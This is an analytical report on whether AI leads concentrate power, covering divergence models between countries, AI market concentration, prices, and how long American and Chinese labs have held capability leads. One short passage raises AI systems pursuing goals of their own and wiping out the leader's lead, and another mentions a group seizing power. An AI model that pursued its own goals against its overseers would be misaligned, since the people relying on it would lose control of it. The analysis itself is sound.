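$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

where 1.4 is the current yearly growth of software efficiency in logarithms. But a constant speed-up adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, whereas $\lambda_x$ makes the gap grow in proportion to its size. The two agree only when the leader happens to be 2.7 times ahead.

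When the logarithm of the leader's technological advantage grows exponentially, the advantage itself grows extremely fast. With $\lambda_x = 0.2$, well inside the range, a leader whose technology is 1.65 times as good would be 40 times ahead after ten years and about 700 billion times ahead after twenty, which is impossible in a real economy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but remain finite.

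Some of the other ranges are guesses too. For $\beta$ and $\rho$, the strengths of the two halves of the flywheel, Sytsma found no empirical precedent and used the full range from 0 to 1. We would learn more from measuring how much a model improves from wider use than from running the simulation again.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every task, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of human ones. If people remain necessary for some tasks, each additional AI worker adds less than the last. A hospital that adds a thousand AI diagnosticians but keeps the same ten surgeons can't do many more operations. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that divergence can still happen, but that the loops running through deployment are weaker while people still do much of the work.

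In the model, AI also cannot disobey or fail. Deploying more of it always helps, so the leader takes no special risk by being first to hand its economy over to AI. In reality, the leader would be the most exposed if those systems pursued goals of their own. A serious failure might wipe out the lead or ruin both economies, but neither outcome is possible in any of the 4,000 runs.

### If the follower reacts late

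To test whether acting only after the gap was obvious would help the follower, Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and introduced one of two policies at the point when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" cuts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

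| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several steps of the loop at once. It is less effective against an intelligence explosion, where even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average when it fails to prevent the gap. Starting strong denial earlier raises its chance of preventing the gap to about 25 percent.

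The contrast partly reflects the size of the policies Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, but only about 12 percent of the positive values are below 0.06, so in most runs the technology keeps reinforcing itself despite the policy. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do much better, but it is hard to see how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose one without controlling something the leader couldn't replace.

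Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Force also matters a great deal for the reinvestment loop, where acting more forcefully at the same late moment raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's two economies don't trade goods with each other, and there are no other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers the whole world and starts from the shape of economic growth. If every country grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate could then rise as it gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with

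$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is the same for everyone. A country's growth rate at any moment is $k$ times its output. Take a leader that starts with 60 units and grows at 3 percent, and a follower that starts with 40 and grows at 2 percent. The leader begins 1.5 times as large. It is 6 times as large after 30 years and about 51 times as large after 33. The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can only describe the years before physical limits bite. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much at all.

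Trade lets countries compete as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that the US could reach that share with a lead in AI. Together, the US and its allies already produce more than half.

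However, no country makes everything it needs. For instance, the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson grants that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but if all countries lose the same proportion, the leader still produces most of the world's output. If output came to double every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover, and Davidson thinks a few weeks of slower growth might seem a very small sacrifice for dominance.

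Davidson finds imitation a much stronger objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A German factory might use American AI to build advanced robots, and the German government could tax what they produce because the robots would be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. An American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian states, or a small group might do so after seizing power.

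Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a product, and by then it would be obsolete. At that speed, six months equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since copying starts with more clues.

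Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mainly about whether followers would have comparable AI in time. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that keeps its best systems for itself, while Davidson imagined several companies selling access. Davidson came to accept that imitation could be too slow if the follower were six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion. But he pointed out that a company like ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Replacing ASML might take the leader many months, even with much better AI.

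Davidson also argues that a leader could keep its advantage after growth stops by claiming resources in space. Otherwise even an enormous lead could be temporary, because followers eventually reach the same technological limits, as with the loop inside the lab. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so far more is available in space. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and it would keep that share after everyone had the same technology. This would make its lead permanent but no larger, unless being first let it claim more than 90 percent.

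Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson would bet against it. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its robots and factories every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally guessed that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, but he later judged the scenario more plausible because doubling might be faster after an intelligence explosion. The company would also need governments not to intervene during those nine months.

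### Trade, imitation and scarce inputs

Trade can stop any country from outgrowing the others indefinitely, even if technology doesn't spread between them. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) model this case in *The World Income Distribution*, with each country making different products. A country that builds up capital faster than average exports more, so the price of its exports falls relative to its imports. The return on further investment at home falls, and demand for other countries' products rises. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate, although some remain much richer than others. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that one percentage point of faster growth lowers the price of a country's exports relative to its imports by about 0.6 points.

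If the same mechanism applied to AI, a leader that sold the world large amounts of cheap software and research would pass much of the benefit on to its customers. Owners of whatever remained scarce, such as minerals or specialised machines, could charge the leader more. But the mechanism depends on countries making different things. If the leader's robots could produce everything that foreigners produce, the leader wouldn't need to buy from them, and Davidson's scenario would apply again.

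Conventional forecasts show fairly small gaps between countries. *AI Meets Trade*, a 2026 OECD paper, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth per person in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. After ten years, a country at the top of that range would have gained about 9 percent in income per person relative to one at the bottom. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use an International Monetary Fund model to project that AI will raise US output by 1.9 to 5.6 percent over a decade. Advanced economies might gain up to twice as much as low-income ones, and if poorer countries have limited access to AI, the US gains more than three times as much as they do.

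These forecasts don't test the explosive scenarios, because they assume modest gains. Cerutti and colleagues put AI's total contribution to productivity at 0.8 to 2.4 percent over the decade. Scarce inputs may not protect everyone either. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reduce the returns to labour and natural resources, the main things many developing countries have to sell.

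The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent for countries that fall behind in AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Two centuries of trade and imitation haven't closed the gap that industry opened. But Britain did lose its lead over other industrial countries. AI could likewise leave most of the world far behind while the United States and China stay close to each other.

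## Whether AI markets tend towards one supplier

Even if the United States and China stay close to each other, a single company could end up selling most of the AI that people and businesses use. Five things can push a market that way:

- Development costs a lot and each extra user costs little, so the largest seller has the lowest cost per user.
- The product becomes more useful as more people join, as a telephone network does. Economists call this a network effect.
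- The product improves with use, because customers generate data that help to train the next version.
- Switching is costly, so customers stay even when a rival is somewhat better or cheaper.
- One firm controls an input that its rivals need.

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that AI markets increasingly tend towards natural monopoly, although it found fierce competition at the time.

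### How many sellers a market can support

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $20 a year to run for each user, and is out of date after a year.

| Users | Development cost per user | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| 100 million | $100 | $120 |
| 500 million | $20 | $40 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $30 |

A seller with a billion users could charge $50 and make a good profit, while a seller with 100 million would lose $70 on every customer at that price. But a seller with 500 million users has costs per customer only $10 higher than the largest seller's. A programmer who prefers the smaller firm's model probably won't give it up to save $10 a year. Once several firms are large and their products differ, economies of scale do little to eliminate any of them.

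If $N$ users each pay $p$, running the model costs $c$ per user and development costs $F$, the number of equal-sized sellers that can cover their costs is at most

$$n = \frac{N(p-c)}{F}$$

A market of a billion users paying $100 each can support eight sellers. If development costs rise to $40 billion, it can support only two. If the number of users also quadruples, it can support eight again.

Korinek and Vipra's argument depends on whether costs or demand grows faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, which steadily reduces the number of sellers that a market of fixed size can support. But better models also enlarge the market, and they couldn't say whether costs or the market would grow faster. Revenue has recently grown very fast for at least one lab, Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026,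 up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic's accounts also show high fixed costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research. That left about $4.2 billion for salaries and everything else. A rival with the same prices and research budget but half the revenue would have been $2.8 billion short before paying salaries. A lab like this needed roughly $11.4 billion of revenue in six months to cover its computing. Costs this high keep small firms out of the frontier, but a big enough market could have room for several labs of this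 size.

This assumes that sellers can charge more than the cost of running the model. If models were identical, each firm could take every customer by charging slightly less than the others, so the price in the example would fall towards $20 and nobody would recover the $10 billion. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this situation, which economists call Bertrand competition. Some firms would eventually stop paying for new models, and the last one left could raise its price. Low prices alone therefore can't show whether a market has healthy competition or is in an early stage of monopoly.

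### Network effects, data and chips

Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms went through a similar sequence in the early 2000s. Many firms entered and lost money for years, and then most disappeared, leaving one or a few that earned monopoly profits. Network effects helped cause this, but they are much weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user, for example, gains little directly when somebody else signs up.

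Learning from use is more plausible, but user data have not been the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. For example, if conversations beyond the first 100 million add almost nothing to a model, a leader with a billion conversations has little advantage over a rival with 100 million.

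Chips are the most concentrated input. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. But Nvidia sold to all the leading developers, so its dominance didn't give any one lab a monopoly. A supplier that also builds models is more of a threat to the labs that depend on it. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI while developing its own models. Anthropic now faces a similar problem, though it has more suppliers. According to Kahn, it has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI sells the Grok models. Anthropic's long contracts with several suppliers make it harder for any one supplier to cut it off.

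Computing power also attracts researchers, who want to run large experiments, so new entrants have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. This hiring advantage and the chip shortage are better reasons to expect a few frontier labs than exactly one.

### How easily customers leave

OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, and a programmer there can switch to another company's model by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other firms took about four fifths of the lost share.

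The market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so a model could lose nearly all of its share and still earn about as much. How quickly a model lost share depended on the type of work. The half-life of its share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play. In translation its share did not decline, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

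Zhang and colleagues stress that OpenRouter's customers are the most likely to switch suppliers, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. Those companies switch less often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of business teams changed supplier in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicts that this loyalty will last because businesses have built the coding tool Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software. Replacing it involves much more than changing a model's name.

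But a company can start using one supplier without dropping another. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, tracks which AI suppliers its business customers pay. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reported that 16 percent of them paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Kharazian considered whether these firms wanted different tools for different teams or were trying out a second supplier before settling on one. In the second case, the overlap should eventually shrink.

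At least half of the businesses that paid for AI in October 2026 paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic that month, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for any AI. The first two figures add up to 85.4 percent, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses must have paid both.

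Individual software products are less likely to mix models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding of rapid turnover, in which models also lost share within each application. Many developers seem to use one model at a time and replace it when a better one comes out. Suppliers still face pressure, because they can lose a developer's whole account at once.

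*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed individual users and found that ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant, though its lead over Google's Gemini was smaller than web traffic would suggest. But 82.4 percent of respondents used at least two assistants. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the share among the general public is probably lower.

### Market shares in 2026

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the four largest firms' combined share from 95 to 81 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's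 Law* calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but it would still count as highly concentrated under the stricter threshold of 1,800 that American authorities adopted in 2023.

The leader has also changed. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Anthropic first passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent. SpaceXAI is far behind, but its share rose from about 4 to 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. These are shares of customers, not of spending, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. This matters because 1 percent of businesses provide about 80 percent of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI get from businesses.

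Estimates of business spending differ on which lab leads, but none shows the market tipping towards one supplier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* gives Anthropic 40 percent of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares match the figures published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Another investment firm, a16z, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and put OpenAI's share at about 56 percent. The two estimates can't both be accurate for the same market, and neither is good enough to settle which lab earns more from businesses. Both show Anthropic and Google gaining on OpenAI.

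### Prices and open-weight models

The average price American businesses paid per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Kharazian reports a further drop of 21 percent in a single month that autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI cut some prices, but customers also moved to cheaper models, which some companies made the default for all their staff.

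Prices fall even faster when adjusted for quality. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls about 70 percent a year, mostly because better or cheaper models appear, since sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue.

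Open-weight models could hold prices down further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable hardware can run the models and sell access. Suppose competing hosts offer an open model for 23 cents per million tokens, and a customer thinks a closed model is worth a dollar more. The closed lab can then charge that customer at most $1.23, even if it has no closed rival.

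Usage figures from mid-2025 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) suggest that customers highly valued the difference in performance between closed and open models. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, eight times as much as open ones at $0.23. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance, but closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. By July 2026, the share processed by closed models from the four leading American labs was down to 23 percent, though their total use was still growing.

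That fall looks smaller when measured by spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* cites an estimate that open-weight models handle about 48 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, and puts their share of spending at roughly 15 percent. Most ordinary businesses hardly use them. Ramp, which measures open-model use through payments to platforms like OpenRouter, found that only 6.4 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, describes a market in which cheap open models do high-volume, low-value work and closed models are still used for the valuable tasks.

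Open-weight models seem to limit what labs can charge for routine work more than for the hardest work. This limit could tighten if an older level of ability becomes good enough for more tasks, or loosen if the best models can do valuable work that no open model can.

### Who earns the profit

A few labs share the market for models, but they don't keep most of what customers pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's short-term computing contracts cost $5 billion in the third quarter, or 29 percent of its revenue. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

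This loss makes the business look worse than it is, because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. By the company's adjusted measure, which also leaves out stock-based pay, its margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. So Anthropic does earn some profit from its models, but a shortage of computing power lets suppliers take a large part of the gain from higher demand.

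The contracts also leave the lab with most of the risk. Anthropic owes much of the money it has promised for computing whether or not anyone uses its models, as Kahn explains, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. If a price war halved its revenue, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers those payments. It has tried to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to customers who commit for several years.

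*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) finds that chip companies have a clearer route to profit than companies selling models or applications, and that both chip and model suppliers are significantly concentrated. Cloud companies have to spend part of their revenue on chips, buildings and electricity. The profit ends up with whoever owns the scarcest of these, and that can change. If chip production caught up with demand, computing would get cheaper, and AI labs would keep more of their revenue or pass the savings on to customers.

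Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion the year before. Most of the tools they use are free or nearly free. Even the leader in a race to build AI can therefore make early profits that are much smaller than the value AI creates.

### If AI can do most work

People who expect a single winner can reply that none of this is strong evidence about later, more powerful AI. The companies may be accepting thin margins now because they hope to be the one that survives. Korinek and Vipra themselves think that AI speeding up AI research could eventually give the leading lab a monopoly. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan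 is building AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Market shares measure only what labs choose to sell. A lab with a large enough lead might keep its best model for itself and use it to design drugs, write software or trade. Customers couldn't switch to or from that model, and its effects would appear in the profits of other industries. A lab can also stay ahead for years while each of its products lasts only months. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value each year, compared with 96 percent for an individual model.

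AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, according to METR, but the company hasn't yet come to dominate the market. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 to 47 percent in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against a future monopoly, because this feedback loop is at an early stage and rivals have their own versions of it.

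Economies of scale also become a weaker argument for monopoly if AI can do most work, because its market would then include much of the economy. In the formula above, $N(p-c)$ would be enormous, so the market would have room for many sellers unless development costs rose just as much. A monopoly would probably require a technical lead that rivals couldn't close, or control of the chips and energy that every lab needs.

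## How long leads in AI have lasted

The second premise of the case for a single winner is that the leader keeps its lead long enough to use it. The record since 2023 gives this little support. No model has led for a full year, first place has often changed within weeks, and Chinese labs have mostly been three to seven months behind American ones. But this record covers only a few years of fairly steady progress, and only models that labs chose to release.

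### Measuring a gap

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill and eventually becomes too easy, so researchers combine many into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses about ten tests in its index and replaces them as models improve, so comparing scores from different versions means little. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June 2026 and only 50 on the September version, though the model hadn't got worse.

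Gaps in points or percentages are also hard to interpret, because a gap that looks small can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. On Epoch's index, the gap in August 2026 was about 3 percent, which was equivalent to more than four months at the recent pace of progress.

Leads measured in months are easier to understand, but the number depends on how one counts. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models come out in steps, and a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. One can defensibly count back to the nearest leading model that scored above the follower, to the nearest one that scored below it, or to a smooth trend line. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, beat OpenAI's o1-mini,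 which was 130 days old, but not the full o1, which was 34 days old. The trend line puts R1 about 67 days behind.

None of these methods can measure a model that a lab keeps private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a chart of public releases can't show how far ahead it was. Followers can hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. But the leaders probably have more to hold back, and Epoch expects its own estimates to be too low for this reason.

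### First place among the American labs

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points. The next 17 leading models stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

However, a company can stay ahead while its newer models replace its older ones. Based on scores and dates Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI held first place for about 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86 percent) between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026. The longest interruption was the 84 days when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led. The seven-week median therefore makes leadership look less stable than it was. OpenAI repeatedly led by a small margin that never grew large.

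Four models took the lead on Epoch's index in the first eight months of 2026, but the leading company changed only once, when Anthropic's Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June. Fable 5 led by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead.

The ranking by Artificial Analysis changed much more often:

| First place from (2026) | Model | Company |
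|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Late February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| Late May | Claude Opus 4.8, then Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

The lead therefore changed companies at least six times in eleven months. The April and May dates are inferences from release dates and the June scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). In January, the top three companies were one point apart, at 50, 49 and 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a larger margin, with Fable 5 about five points ahead of the best model from any other company.

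Google provides the best evidence that a lab can recover quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among labs, behind two Chinese companies. On 28 October, Google ranked first (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users had access to its model. Three weeks later, Anthropic was first again.

The two indices give different results for 2026 because they use different tests and include different versions of models. Nobody has much of a lead if the choice of tests determines who is first.

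### The gap with China

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch found that the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table extends the comparison into 2026 using Epoch's September 2026 figures. It lists Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese model and shows how much earlier an American model first scored at least as high.

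| Chinese model | Released | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4 | 420 days |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | o3 | 100 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days |
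| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

The lag fell steeply until R1, grew again during 2025 and was about five months for most of 2026. These lags are measured on the day the follower releases a model, when it is closest to the leader. Epoch's average is higher partly because it also counts the days between the follower's releases.

The gap in capability between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk much less than the gap in time. In early May 2024, just before DeepSeek-V2 came out, the best Chinese model was nearly 11 points behind in Epoch's scores and 14 months behind in time. In mid-July 2026, just before Kimi K3, it was still 9 points behind, but the lag had halved to seven months. Each month of lag now corresponds to more than twice as many points because progress sped up after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,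 appeared in September 2024. The leading scores rose by 6 points a year before then and have risen by 14 points a year since.

### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is similar. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI put this gap at four months, or 8 points. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the estimate rises to six months.

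By the end of the year the gap was smaller on at least one index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because nothing newer had replaced it. Moonshot was already selling access to the model in October, so part of the 64 days was its own delay in releasing the weights. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

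Other tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If developers train too closely on public tests, their models will look better than they are, so the gap of two or three months on public indices probably understates how far behind the followers are.

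### How followers catch up

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader often speeds up its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how R1 was made. Researchers also take their knowledge to new employers. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to matter more if competition between the two countries intensifies, since AI companies are easier targets than classified government laboratories.

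A rival can also learn a lot from the fact that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model. But the release in September 2024 showed that letting a model think for longer improved its answers, which had been uncertain until then. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Followers also need less computing power to reach the same ability. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 less than two years earlier, and R1 scored 13 points higher. Better algorithms explain much of this. Part of the reduction may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In that case, the follower benefits from work that the stronger model's developer has already done.

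Distillation is hard to stop because a lab that sells answers can't easily control what customers do with them. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

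People disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

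The second view seems more plausible. If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 80 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what developers typically use to train a large model. That much data could help a great deal with the last stage of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, but it couldn't replace the earlier stages. A lab also can't distil a model before it has access to it, so distillation is a poor way to take the lead, though it can keep a follower only a few months behind.

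### What keeps a lead open

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread to rivals slowly. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and ASML has kept its lead in chip-printing machines. These leads depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power.

China is far behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. But comparing two sites doesn't measure the total computing capacity Chinese labs can use. Anthropic's *2028*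 (2026) describes servers with banned chips that smugglers diverted to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Chinese AI labs trail American ones by less than their shortage of chips would suggest. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. If a Chinese lab had an eleventh of a rival's computing power and could make up for it only by waiting for more efficient software, it would wait about 21 months. This assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year, roughly the rate that Sytsma's RAND model used. The actual lag is about five months. Chips from abroad, distillation and borrowed ideas probably account for much of the difference. American computing power is also split among several labs and their customers, so no single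 American model gets all of it.

Secrecy and better internal tools can preserve a lead as well, especially if a lab's own models speed up its research. A lab with many users can also learn from their feedback, though the developer of an open model may never see how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead by continually training on such feedback.

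### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks American policy could make the US lead over China much longer. In its first scenario, the US stops chip smuggling, restricts Chinese labs' use of foreign data centres and curbs distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second scenario, the US leaves these loopholes open. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI than the US because it adopts AI faster and sells it cheaply abroad.

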